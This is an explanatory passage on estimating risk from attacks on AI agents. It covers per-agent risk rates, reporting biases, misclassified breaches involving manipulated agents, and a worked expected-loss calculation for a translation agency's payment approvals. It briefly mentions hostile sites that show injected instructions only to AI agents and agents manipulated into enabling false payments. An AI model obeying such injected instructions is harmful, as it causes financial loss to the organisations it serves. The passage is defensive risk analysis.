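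Risk can fall even as the number of successful attacks rises. If successful attacks triple while the number of agents grows tenfold, the risk per agent falls by 70%. Check Point's percentage is a share of prompts, not companies, so a company cannot use it to determine its chance of a loss.

Reporting inflates the count of attacks in some ways and lowers it in others. Researchers and security firms have more reason to publish an attack that worked than one that failed, and several outlets may then retell the same case, making it look like several. However, victims often keep losses private, web searches miss pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show its injected instructions only to AI agents.

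Investigators may also misclassify combined attacks. Suppose 20 of 100 breaches involved a manipulated agent, but the companies kept the agent's prompts and retrieved documents in only five of those 20 cases. Investigators would identify five combined attacks and record the other 15 as ordinary credential theft. A lack of confirmed cases is therefore weaker evidence that such attacks are rare when companies do not keep joined logs.

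### Turning a test result into a range

The translation agency cannot settle the dispute, but it can work out whether the answer would change its decision. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance that someone steals a project manager's login is between 2% and 20%. Its test gave an upper bound of 14% on the chance that one attempt succeeds, and 78% on the chance that at least one of ten does. If a thief makes ten attempts, the chance of a false payment in a year is at most 0.2 × 0.78, or about 16%.

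If fees are capped at £3,000 and each successful attack produces one false payment, the expected loss is at most about £470 a year. The agency might reasonably keep the approval step and spend its time on another attack path. If the same path could release £300,000, the maximum expected loss would be about £47,000 a year. The agency could then pay for more trials to narrow the range, or lower the cap, which reduces the possible loss however common the attacks are.
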